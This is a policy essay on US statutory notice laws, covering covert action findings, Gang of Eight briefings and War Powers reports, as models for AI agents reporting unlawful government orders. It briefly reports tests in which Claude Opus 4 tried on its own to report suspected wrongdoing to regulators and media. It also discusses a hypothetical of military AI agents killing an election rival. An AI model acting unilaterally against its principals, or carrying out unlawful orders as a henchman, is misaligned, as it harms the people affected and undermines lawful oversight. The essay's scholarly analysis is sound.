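# Statutory notice to legislatures and courts as a model for AI reporting

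## What a statutory notice is and what an AI report would be

A statutory notice is a report that a law requires one body to send to another when a stated event occurs. Legislatures use these notices to monitor government work that the public cannot see. The US president must notify Congress about sending forces into hostilities and about covert action, which is government activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The government must also make certain disclosures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews US intelligence surveillance in secret. Some legal scholars now ask whether AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with limited human direction, could send a similar report to a legislature or court if a government gave them an unlawful instruction.

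Notice laws cover only the events they list, and they mostly rely on the executive to report on itself. A good deal of what outsiders learn about unlawful orders comes instead from officials who object and tell someone. In January 2026 two anonymous US officials did so through their lawyers. Whistleblower Aid's *Anonymous Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026) concerned a memo that authorised Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers to enter homes without consent or a warrant from a federal judge, to arrest people for removal from the country. Two weeks later Senator Blumenthal (2026), who had received the disclosure, sent it to the Secretary of Homeland Security and ICE's acting director with a letter of protest. The department says the policy is lawful. Its spokesperson said that everyone it serves with an administrative warrant, which an agency issues without a judge, has already had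 due process and a final order of removal (Common Dreams, 2026). A lawyer at Whistleblower Aid answered that no court had found that ICE may enter homes on that basis.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists older scandals that it says came out solely because employees and officers spoke up: the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, the abuses at Abu Ghraib, Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks and Operation Fast and Furious, a federal investigation that let guns reach Mexican traffickers. "Solely" is a little strong, since reporters did much to expose My Lai, but in each case someone with inside knowledge supplied the evidence. These insiders differed widely in whom they told. Daniel Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers to newspapers, a soldier at Abu Ghraib handed photographs to Army investigators, and a federal firearms agent took Fast and Furious to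 a senator's office.

An AI agent doing the same jobs may tell no one. Human officials have some legal protection when they refuse to break the law, they may face prosecution under a later president, and they bring their own moral commitments to work. O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason to expect any of this to apply to government AI by default. They expect its builders to make it guard government secrets, and they suspect that officials will then give it their most controversial work. They offer no example of officials doing this, though an official would only have to notice how the AI differs from human staff.

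Their article is a research agenda. It asks whether executive-branch AI could "automatically whistleblow to Congress in appropriate cases", send designated committees updates in real time, or comply automatically with congressional subpoenas. A less ambitious version would have a separate AI system audit the government's AI without revealing sensitive information. For the courts, the agenda asks whether government AI could comply automatically with court orders, and how judges could be confident that they have accurate information about its use. It proposes no design for any of this. Most of the difficulty with whistleblowing to Congress lies in deciding which cases are appropriate.

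### Refusing an order and reporting it

Most existing work on unlawful orders to AI agents is about refusal. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, to obey a broad set of legal rules even when their principals (the people or bodies they serve) tell them otherwise. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines a law-following AI as one that refuses illegal orders and refuses illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. Its opposite is the "AI henchman", which treats the law only as a source of trouble for its principal and breaks it when that benefits the principal.

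The case for requiring refusal is strongest in government because the usual penalties work worst there. Legal immunities shield officials and the state from many lawsuits, and the threat of prison does not deter an AI agent. *Law-Following AI* also points out that under ordinary agency law, a human agent's duty to obey already covers only lawful instructions. The proposal gives priority to foundational rules, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law, and would let an agent run some legal risk rather than require perfect obedience to every statute. Scholars at the 2025 workshop worried about perfect enforcement because people resent it even for laws they approve of, such as traffic rules, and legislators may never have intended some rules to apply so strictly.

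Reporting an order is separate from refusing it. *Law-Following AI* describes a scenario set in 2032 in which a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and they hack the rival's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Law-following agents would refuse, but if they did nothing more, the president could look for another tool, and nobody outside the chain of command would know about the order. An agent could also carry out an order whose legality it doubted and report it anyway. An agent can refuse on its own, but to report, it needs someone entitled to receive the report and has to hand over the government's information. If an agent refuses by mistake, some of the government's work goes undone, whereas an agent that reports by mistake accuses a person in front of an outside body and may give away a secret.

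### The six parts of a notice

Any notice rule has to settle six things. A familiar example is the rule that US banks must report payments that look criminal.

| Part | What it settles | The bank's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The event or legal finding that brings the duty into force | The bank suspects that a payment above a set amount involves a crime |
| Sender | Who owes the report | The bank |
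| Recipient | Who must get it | The Treasury's financial crimes bureau |
| Deadline | How soon | Normally 30 days after the bank first detects the facts |
| Content | What it must say | The people, accounts and amounts, and why the payment looks suspicious |
| Consequence | What follows from sending it, or from failing to | Investigators may open a case; a bank that fails to file risks a penalty |

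The bank reports on suspicion, so it need not prove anything, and it often lets the payment through. It reports on someone else's conduct, whereas the executive notifies Congress about its own. In this respect, an AI agent that reported an order from its own agency would be more like a bank reporting a customer to the authorities.

The comparison fails for the sender, because a bank is a legal person with duties that a regulator can enforce against it, and an AI agent is not. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that the law today imposes duties on persons, so there is as yet no law for an AI agent to break. The paper proposes making AI agents "legal actors", entities with legal duties but not necessarily any rights. It suggests that Congress fund an agency's AI agents only on condition that they follow the law, which the agency would have to show by a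 specified test before deploying them. Congress could presumably attach a duty to report in the same way, though it would then have to specify all six parts.

### Three arrangements

People could mean at least three different things by "AI reporting", and an argument for one does not carry over to the others.

When an official reports on the government's use of AI, the AI is the subject of the notice, as a military deployment might be, and the sender is a person with a legal duty. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has proposed a statute requiring this kind of notice. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) uses her phrase "double black box" to explain why Congress might need one. Even the designers of AI systems cannot fully explain them, and national security secrecy hides the systems from outsiders. Congress depends on the executive for the information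 it needs to oversee the executive. A notice law can compel officials to supply that information, but it still relies on those officials, who may have something to hide.

An AI may also do the clerical work of preparing or sending a report that an official already owes, while the duty stays with the official. Live updates to committees and automatic compliance with subpoenas are both examples, provided that a law or a subpoena has already fixed what the committee is to get. Neither requires the AI to judge anyone's conduct. A live feed could pass each entry in an agency's log to a committee as it appeared, so the official could not delay, edit or forget it. Executive branch lawyers would object because they review material before Congress sees it, partly to decide what to withhold under executive privilege (the president's claim to keep certain communications confidential), and a fully automatic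 system would skip that review.

Current policy is moving the other way. ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026) describes an executive order of November 20, 2026 that requires notice to the White House. When Congress requests information about a contractor's communications or work with the executive branch, the contractor must immediately tell the White House and its contracting agency. It must also follow the administration's instructions on withholding material the administration considers privileged. A contractor that disobeys can lose its contract and its eligibility for future ones. The White House counsel had already told agencies to get explicit permission before letting employees testify to Congress. A company that supplies an AI model to an agency holds a federal contract, so the order would seem to cover it.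 The company could hardly sell a model that answered subpoenas automatically without risking its federal business.

Finally, an AI may, on its own initiative, report its principal for a suspected unlawful instruction or act. Only this kind of message counts here as an AI report. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*, a commentary for corporate compliance staff, discusses Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, in which the model sometimes tried to report suspected wrongdoing to regulators, law enforcement and the media. No report reached a real regulator. The tests complicate the prediction that AI will stay silent by default, since they suggest that developers may have to train for silence as well as for reporting. They are weak evidence that such reports would be accurate or would reach anyone with the power to act.

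The trigger is the hardest part of an AI report to write. A live feed can run on events that software can recognise, such as a new entry in a log, but an AI report depends on a legal judgment. An agent inside an agency may see only one step of an operation and not know whether a judge has signed a warrant. Skill at legal reasoning is probably not the main obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop proceedings that the best law school exam grade for GPT-3.5, in 2022, was a B, and that OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades, though an exam question states all the facts.

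An AI agent that has all the facts may still face a dispute about the law. An agent processing arrests under the ICE memo would have had to choose between the department's reading of the law and Whistleblower Aid's. The president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and usually delegates it to the Attorney General, who delegates it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It is an open constitutional question whether Congress may require AI agents to refuse an order that this office has approved, though O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that it may. A duty to report would interfere less with the president's legal authority than a duty to refuse, because the order would still go ahead, but it would interfere more with the president's control over information. The November order suggests how firmly a White House can defend that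 control.

### A committee and a court as recipients

A legislative committee may hear from anyone, including anonymous informants and people who have no lawsuit or personal injury. Its response is a political choice: it can write to the agency, hold hearings, issue subpoenas, change the law, cut off funding, or do nothing. *Blumenthal Demands Accountability for Secret ICE Policy*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, identifies him as Ranking Member, or senior minority member, of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A senator in that position can publicise a disclosure and demand answers, but the majority generally controls subpoenas and the hearing schedule, so the same report may get a very different reception after an election. Informants also have to trust the people they write to. In *You may be the key to oversight*, a newsletter addressed to civil servants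 after the November 2026 elections, Torti (2026) calls them key to congressional oversight and says that members of Congress still have work to do to rebuild trust with would-be whistleblowers.

A court decides cases that parties bring before it and does not open an inquiry because somebody sends it a tip. Whoever brings a case must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court can remedy. After hearing both sides, a court can issue an order that binds the government, which a senator's letter cannot do. The ICE disclosure also reached a court, as evidence in a case that somebody else had brought. It entered the record of the federal lawsuit *Gibson Brown v. Mullin* as Exhibit A on April 2, 2026, twelve weeks after the disclosure's date. If an AI agent had emailed the same pages to a judge, the judge would have had no case in which to consider them.

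Twelve weeks may also be too slow. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI systems can act so fast, and in such close coordination, that the government finishes before a court can step in, leaving injured people to seek compensation afterwards. Some questions never reach a judge. *Law-Following AI* considers having an agent decide what is lawful by predicting how a court would rule, but concedes that many rules that bind the executive are "unlikely ever to come before a court in justiciable form", meaning a form that a judge could decide. A report that an order broke one of those rules would be useful to a committee but of almost no use to a court.

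## Covert action: notice to the intelligence committees and the Gang of Eight

The House and Senate intelligence committees already receive secret reports about government work that will probably never come before a judge. The most detailed rules for these reports, in the National Security Act of 1947, concern covert action. Congress wrote most of them after discovering that a president had withheld information from it.

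### What the law requires now

Section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *General congressional oversight provisions*, gives the president a general duty to keep both congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not started. The president does not need the committees' approval to go ahead.

The president must also promptly report any illegal intelligence activity to the committees, with any steps taken or planned to correct it. This is the closest these laws come to requiring a report of an unlawful order, and an AI report would have nearly the same trigger. The rule is weak because it relies on the president to report, even when the president gave the order. A president whose lawyers approved the activity will also see nothing illegal to report. The rule probably works best when senior officials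 find that someone below them broke the law and want to correct it.

Section 3093 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, governs covert action. Before any agency acts, the president must determine in a written "finding" that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president may decide first, but someone must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. Apart from that emergency rule, a finding cannot approve something that has already happened. No finding can authorise a violation of the Constitution or a statute. A finding must name every agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it, and state whether the president expects to use outsiders, such as a foreign government or a private arms dealer.

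Agencies may not spend money on a covert action until the president has issued a finding. An AI agent told to pay a foreign broker could check whether a finding exists, when the president signed it and whether it names the agent's own agency, but only if its operators gave it access to a document that very few people see. The agent would still have to judge whether the operation broke a statute, because a president is unlikely to sign a finding that says it does.

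The president must normally report the finding in writing to both committees before the action starts. If the president determines that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential to limit access, the president may notify only the Gang of Eight: the four party leaders of the House and Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The law also provides for cases in which the president tells nobody in Congress beforehand.

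| Kind of notice | Who receives it | When | What the president must add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Both intelligence committees | Before the action starts | A signed copy of the finding for each committee's chair |
| Limited | The Gang of Eight, and any other congressional leaders the president chooses | Before the action starts | The signed copies, written reasons for the limit, and a general description for the other committee members |
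| Late | Both intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion" | The signed copies, and reasons for not giving prior notice |

Late notice has to go to more people than limited notice. A president who tells nobody beforehand must later inform the full intelligence committees, not just the Gang of Eight. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* interprets the statute the same way. The service's later survey, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), instead treats the "timely" report as a follow-up to a Gang of Eight notice, which does not fit the wording of section 3093.

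A limited notice can stay limited for a long time. Within 180 days of giving reasons for limiting access, the president must either open the finding to every member of both committees or submit new reasons for keeping it closed, and can keep submitting new reasons every 180 days. The statute sends these only to the people who already know about the finding, not to all committee members as the older history states. Sending them to all members would be a stronger check. The other members get the general description, which the president can keep as vague as the reasons for secrecy require.

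The same notice rules apply when the president significantly changes an approved action or begins a significant new undertaking under an earlier finding. In deciding what is significant, the president must consider, among other things, the risk to life, the cost, and the damage to foreign relations if the operation leaked. Section 3093 provides no penalty for failing to give notice.

### From the hostage rescue to the Iran arms sales

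The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 required the executive to report CIA covert operations to as many as eight committees. In April 1980 President Carter told none of them before a military team tried and failed to rescue American hostages in Iran. The Director of Central Intelligence, Stansfield Turner, briefed the intelligence committees afterwards. Most members reportedly understood why, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, thought the silence showed distrust. He suggested that a future president could tell a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure later that year, in a law that also cut the number of committees to two. Bayh wanted to ensure that presidents told at least some members, although people now mostly discuss the procedure as a way to limit how many are told.

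The bill's sponsors expected Congress, not the president, to control what happened after the eight leaders were notified. Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill in the Senate, said the leaders would decide when the full committees should hear about an operation, and that the committees would write procedures for this. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in the committees' rules. Members who took part in the briefings said the procedures that did exist came from the executive branch.

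The 1980 law also allowed late notice "in a timely fashion", a phrase the Reagan administration soon interpreted very loosely. In November 1985 the CIA helped ship Hawk anti-aircraft missiles from Israel to Iran without a written finding. Reagan signed one on December 5 to approve what the agency had already done, and his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed it. On January 17, 1986 Reagan signed a new finding that authorised secret missile transfers to Iran, which the administration hoped would help free Americans held in Lebanon. In it, he directed the CIA's director, William Casey, not to tell Congress until he said otherwise. Reagan had still not lifted that instruction in November, almost ten months later, when a Lebanese magazine published the story. By then officials had also sent profits from the sales to the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua whose funding Congress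 had cut off.

The Congressional Research Service (2006) describes an informal agreement between Casey and the Senate committee, the "Casey Accords", on how the CIA would report covert action. In 1986 Casey signed an addendum promising prior notice whenever an ongoing operation would supply significant military equipment for the first time. He reportedly signed it several months after the January finding, while the committee still knew nothing about the missiles.

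Congress rewrote the law in 1991, and several of the new rules match parts of the affair. Officials had claimed that Reagan approved the first shipments orally, so findings must now be in writing. They also can't be retroactive, as the one that Poindexter destroyed was. The sales had relied on Israel and private middlemen, and a finding must now disclose plans to use such outsiders.

Congress had less success with timing. In December 1986 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that "timely" left the president almost unlimited discretion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the executive branch maintained during work on the 1991 act that the Constitution lets a president withhold notice for as long as the president thinks necessary. The House and Senate negotiators answered in their explanatory report that "timely" means "within a few days", but they left the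 term undefined in the statute. They also conceded that they could not stop a president from claiming a constitutional right to wait longer.

President George H. W. Bush wrote to the chairman of the House committee that he expected to give notice within a few days, and that he would rely on his constitutional powers if he ever took longer. Robert Gates, his nominee to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if a president withheld notice for more than a few days. The phrase "in a timely fashion" is still in the law, and no court has ruled on what it means. A president who waited six months would be ignoring the negotiators' reading but could cite Bush's letter.

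The 1991 act also bans any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". Reagan's 1981 executive order on intelligence had used similar words in its definition of covert action, and the act turned them into a prohibition. Congress had a recent example of the danger from 1987, when the Comptroller General found that a State Department office had used prohibited covert propaganda to win support at home for the administration's policy in Latin America.

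The ban depends on intent. If the CIA plants a false story in a foreign newspaper and American papers repeat it, this breaks the ban only if someone meant that to happen. Covert action is also defined as action meant to influence conditions abroad, so the finding procedure would not cover the scenario in *Law-Following AI* in which a president has AI agents kill an election rival at home. No finding could authorise the killing, but the duty to report findings would not reveal it either. If an intelligence agency carried it out, the president who ordered it would be the person required to report it as illegal.

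### The surveillance briefings

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications to and from the United States without warrants from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. For the most part, the administration briefed only the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees, a group known as the Gang of Four. The public learned of the programme from the *New York Times* in December 2005.

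On July 17, 2003, after one of these briefings, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand. He said that he was neither a technician nor an attorney, and that because the secrecy rules kept him from consulting staff or lawyers, he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, much less endorse it. He put a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms, and the programme continued. He wrote the letter more than two years before the scandal, so it is better evidence of how the restrictions affected him than anything he said afterwards. A legislator who received a report about an AI system would have the same trouble, because few could judge whether a model had acted unlawfully without help from someone who understood how it worked.

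The administration may not have had the right to limit notice to such a small group. Section 3093's definition of covert action excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, and intercepting calls to find terrorists seems to fit that description. Such activities fall under section 3092, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, which requires officials to keep both committees fully informed and has no Gang of Eight option. Representative Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, made this argument to Bush in January 2006. If she was right, the administration broke the reporting law for four years, whether or not the surveillance itself was legal.

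Defenders of the briefings relied on a qualification at the start of section 3092, which requires officials to report "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. Custom also supported the briefings, since presidents were briefing small groups of leaders before the intelligence committees existed. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither statute nor the committees' rules provide for Gang of Four briefings, although committee leaders have reportedly accepted them.

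Harman seems to have the better reading. Under section 3091, nothing in the act lets officials withhold information from the committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorised disclosure. The "due regard" clause must let officials withhold something, perhaps an informant's name, but it is hard to see how it permits hiding a whole programme from most of both committees for years.

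Arguments over these briefings, and over what the CIA had told congressional leaders about its harsh interrogations, led to the most recent substantial changes. In 2009 the House committee voted to replace the Gang of Eight provision with procedures that the committees would write themselves. The Obama administration "strongly objected", and the president's advisers said they would recommend a veto. The House eventually accepted a milder Senate version, which became part of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2010. The act required the president to give written reasons for limiting notice, to review the limit every 180 days and to give the other committee members a general description. It also entitled the committees to ask for the legal basis of an operation.

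The 2010 act did not give the Gang of Eight a right to bring a lawyer or a technical expert, which Rockefeller had needed. Congress has changed these rules little since. In 2014 it required presidents to plan for leaks of covert action, and the latest amendment listed in the U.S. Code, from December 2023, replaced one word. The intelligence division of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) has no section devoted to findings or the Gang of Eight.

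### What members can do after a briefing

A member who objects to an operation can tell the president, and this occasionally works. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who had chaired the House committee, reportedly said in 2009 that he had complained to Bush at least once and gotten a policy changed. He called it "nuts" for members to say they could do nothing.

Members can also try to cut off funding, though this is slow. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a reserve fund that Congress has already filled, so it does not have to ask Congress first. Congress must then refill the fund, generally every year. The eight could urge their committees not to refill it, but they would have to explain why, and the executive may be insisting that they not tell anyone else about the operation.

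Congress has sometimes passed laws to stop or limit covert operations. Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action* describes how Edward Boland, the Democratic chairman of the House committee, backed restrictions on Reagan's support for the Contras. He also arranged a secret session to inform the whole House before a debate. Major newspapers had already reported details of the operation when Boland joined the public debate, so he did not have to persuade colleagues to vote against something they had never heard of. In 1984 Congress banned further US funding for the rebels. Under the next president, Congress put conditions on lethal aid to Angolan rebels, and a senior US official later said the conditions had helped the peace negotiations.

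The Senate committee also has some leverage over appointments. In May 2006, shortly before its hearing on Michael Hayden's nomination to lead the CIA, the administration briefed both full committees on the surveillance programme he had run. Any committee member may press for wider notice of this kind, and either committee can demand documents about a covert action. Just Security nonetheless describes most of the committees' record as poor. It says members are reluctant to seek outside views and easily stalled when an administration resists.

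Members cannot veto a covert action, and Senator Howard Baker made sure that the 1980 law said so. They also cannot speak freely about what they have learned, which makes it hard to persuade anyone who was not briefed. In 2026 Senator Ron Wyden filed two amendments about secret activities that troubled him. Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, ruled that they were late, and the committee upheld the ruling by nine votes to eight. Wyden wrote that the majority had refused even to let him discuss the activities, and that he could recall nothing similar in more than 25 years on the committee. He and Senator Martin Heinrich put their objections in the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). They could say that they had "deep concerns" but not what the concerns were about, so a reader cannot tell whether the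 activities were covert action.

Supporters of narrow notice argue that people would die if some operations leaked, and that eight senior members are enough to question the president. The negotiators of the 1991 act accepted narrow notice for operations of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life", and expected the executive to limit knowledge of them among its own staff just as strictly. Critics answer that presidents use the procedure too often and tell the eight too little. They add that the eight cannot take notes, consult counsel or talk to committee colleagues, and that officials sometimes present a programme as already settled.

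Secrecy is much easier to justify for a rescue mission that will be over in a week than for a surveillance programme that runs for years. Congress seems to have had short operations in mind in 1980. The records are secret, so it is hard to judge how often presidents have kept to such operations. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether presidents had generally limited Gang of Eight notices to highly sensitive covert actions, or whether the eight had ever used their discretion to inform the full committees.

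### Covert action and military operations since 2025

By law, the full intelligence committees normally receive notice, and notifying only the Gang of Eight is an exception for covert action. Briefing the same eight people about air strikes or raids is mostly a custom, though the War Powers Resolution has its own rules on consulting Congress and reporting within 48 hours. News coverage nevertheless often treats every Gang of Eight briefing as legally required. Senator Warner's office (2026) posted an account that describes the eight as the group the administration must notify of most intelligence operations.

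A military operation can be secret without being a covert action, because section 3093 exempts traditional military activities and routine support for them. The 1991 negotiators described these activities as operations under a US military commander, connected with current or expected hostilities, where the US role in the overall operation is or will be public, even if parts of it stay secret. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has worried that the military applies one category, "operational preparation of the environment", too broadly and so avoids oversight by the intelligence committees. This category includes scouting targets before a possible mission.

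Venezuela provides an example of each kind of operation. In October 2025 President Trump confirmed that he had authorised CIA covert action there, which required a finding and notice under section 3093. On January 3, 2026 US forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, without advance notice to Congress. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the White House feared leaks, and that he could not have told members when the raid would happen because it depended on conditions on the night (The Washington Times, 2026). The administration also called the raid a law enforcement action with military support, according to Scripps News.

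The administration could not have used the late notice provision for the raid. Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the raid "simply cannot fit" the definition of covert action (Jacobson, 2026). The government announced its role straight away and evidently always meant to. Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight two days later, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026).

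The administration has been inconsistent in giving notice of attacks on Iran. Jacobson says it told Republicans but not Democrats before the June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, while the Washington Examiner reports that the Gang of Eight received no notice. Before the larger attack of February 28, 2026, Rubio called the eight the night before and reached seven. OPB's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026) describes the attack, which Congress had not authorised, as aimed at overthrowing the Iranian regime.

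Rubio and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, had also briefed the eight on February 24. They discussed the intelligence and the possible timing of strikes but did not mention that the administration was considering regime change, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. If that is accurate, the leaders learned of the operation in advance but not of its main purpose. Afterwards the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said little more than that the matter was serious and that the administration had to make its case to the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer says Trump administration must ‘make its case’* (2026).

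Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was more direct once the strikes had begun, saying on television that he had seen no intelligence that Iran was about to attack the United States first. A member can apparently contradict a president in public by saying what the secret material lacked, without revealing its contents.

This only works if the agencies keep sending the material. In November 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the intelligence agencies had reduced the flow of intelligence to Congress during Trump's second term. Lenta.ru covered the report for Russian readers in *Спецслужбы США дважды прекращали передачу разведданных Конгрессу* (2026). According to its headline, the agencies stopped the flow twice. Sending less intelligence would not necessarily break the notice laws, which cover intelligence activities more clearly than they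 cover the agencies' analysis of foreign events, but it would leave members like Warner with less to check a president's claims against.

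## War Powers reports: notice within 48 hours

Presidents must also report to Congress within 48 hours when they send the armed forces into danger abroad. Most of these reports are short public letters, so members can discuss them with staff, lawyers and voters, which the Gang of Eight cannot do after a secret briefing. The duty comes from the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in November 1973, after years of war in Vietnam and a bombing campaign in Cambodia that it had not authorised. Some AI bills have since borrowed the 48-hour deadline. The Resolution also requires a president to stop fighting after 60 days unless Congress has authorised it, a time limit that the covert action laws lack.

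### From the first deployment to the sixtieth day

The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. The House committee that explained this rule in 1973 said that consulting meant asking members for advice while the decision was still open, not merely informing them. Rubio's calls to the Gang of Eight on the night before the February attack on Iran probably did not meet that standard. The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* (2025) notes that the statute imposes no direct consequence on a president who skips this step.

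The reporting duty is more exact. If Congress has not declared war or authorised the action, the president must send a written report within 48 hours of doing any of the following:

- sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where the circumstances clearly indicate that hostilities are imminent
- sending forces equipped for combat into another country's territory, airspace or waters, except purely for supply, replacement, repair or training
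- substantially enlarging a combat-equipped force that is already in another country

The report must explain why the president sent the forces, what constitutional and legislative authority the president relied on, and the likely scope and duration of the operation. It goes to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate (a senior member of the majority party), and then to each chamber's foreign affairs committee. While the forces remain, the president must send an update at least every six months.

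Only the first kind of deployment starts the 60-day clock. A president who sends armed marines to guard an embassy in a peaceful capital must report it but can leave them there for years. Once forces enter hostilities, the 60 days run from the date when the president reported or should have reported, whichever is earlier. If Congress does nothing, the president must stop the fighting when the 60 days end. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) lists the exceptions. The fighting may continue if Congress has declared war, specifically authorised it or extended the period by law, or if an armed attack on the United States has left Congress unable to meet. The president can also take up to 30 more days by certifying in writing that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

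The clock runs from the date a report was due, so a president can't avoid it by staying silent, but someone then has to establish that a report was due. Congress has done this at least once, according to experts whose session with congressional staff is summarised in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*. In 1983 it passed a resolution determining that American marines in Lebanon had entered hostilities and allowing them to stay for 18 months.

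The 1973 law also let Congress order a withdrawal at any time by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority of each chamber and does not go to the president for signature. Ten years later, in *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only through a measure that passes both chambers and goes to the president to sign or veto. The case concerned a former student whom the House had voted to deport after immigration officials had let him stay. Most lawyers think the same reasoning makes a withdrawal order by concurrent resolution unenforceable. Michael Glennon has argued that the Court could treat war differently, because the Constitution gives Congress war powers of its own. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) sets out Glennon's argument but says the Court is unlikely to accept it soon.

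Congress responded to *Chadha* by giving joint resolutions on withdrawal a fast route to a vote in the Senate, though not in the House. A president can veto a joint resolution, as Trump did in 2019 with one that would have ended US support for the Saudi war in Yemen (DeCamp 2026, *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so in practice opponents of a war now need that margin to stop it, although the law's drafters expected that a president would need a majority in Congress to continue it.

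### What the reports say and leave out

Researchers at New York University's Reiss Center on Law and Security have collected every unclassified 48-hour report they could find, more than 120 by July 24, 2025. The War Powers Resolution Reporting Project's *Methodology* explains how they recorded each report's date, location, stated purpose, claimed legal authority, type of forces, expected duration and, if known, actual duration. Another researcher checked the coding, and reviewers with experience in the executive branch made spot checks.

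The trigger was harder to record because presidents rarely say which of the three kinds of deployment they are reporting, although the 60-day limit depends on it. The Reiss researchers name the Ford administration as the notable exception. By the usual count, only one report cites the hostilities clause. Ford sent it in May 1975, about the rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized. The fighting was over by then, so the time limit made no difference.

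Later presidents have generally written that they are reporting "consistent with" the Resolution. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, explains that this vagueness lets an administration argue later that its letter concerned one of the other two kinds of deployment and never started a clock.

The Reiss researchers therefore inferred the trigger from each letter's wording, using the executive branch's own definitions wherever they could. This limited the role of their own opinions, but it means their count of hostilities is close to the count presidents would accept. It also affects their figures for duration, because if a president reports the air strikes of one long campaign as separate events, the database shows several short operations.

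Most of the fighting that presidents report as defence or rescue ends quickly. Just Security looked at nearly 40 reports of actual or imminent hostilities in which the stated purpose was to respond to a threat, protect Americans or their property, or rescue someone. In 30 of these cases, the operation ended within a day or two, before the president had filed the report. Congress can use such a report to question the president or prepare for the next operation, but the report arrives too late to affect the operation it describes.

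The letters also tend to be brief. In his report of March 2, 2026 on the attack on Iran, Trump cited Iran's support for terrorism, its weapons and its nuclear programme. He did not address why he had attacked without authorisation from Congress, as Manes (2026) noted in *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress*. After the first letter, the law requires no further report before the 60 days run out.

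Much military activity never enters the database. Five of the letters mention a classified annex, and presidents may have sent other, entirely secret reports that outsiders cannot count. The executive branch holds that the Resolution covers only the armed forces, so covert operations fall outside it. It also holds that no 48-hour report is due when Congress has already authorised the fighting, so a president who reads an old authorisation more broadly has fewer new reports to make. President George W. Bush reported the start of the campaign against terrorism in 2001, and his successors extended it to new enemies under the same authorisation, describing much of this only in their six-monthly updates.

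The researchers also examined a sample of operations that presidents never reported, drawn from two Congressional Research Service lists. Those lists are incomplete, so nobody can say what share of the deployments that required a report got one.

### Who decides what counts as hostilities

Congress did not define "hostilities" in the statute. The House committee said in its 1973 report that it chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict". The committee meant it to include a confrontation in which nobody had fired but there was a "clear and present danger" of fighting. In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a much narrower working definition, under which US units had to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile units. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* argues for the committee's meaning, because Congress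 passed the law over the objections of the executive branch, which later reinterpreted it. This is a strong argument about how to read the statute, but the president applies the definition first, and courts have so far dismissed lawsuits over the 60-day limit, including those by members of Congress, without deciding who is right.

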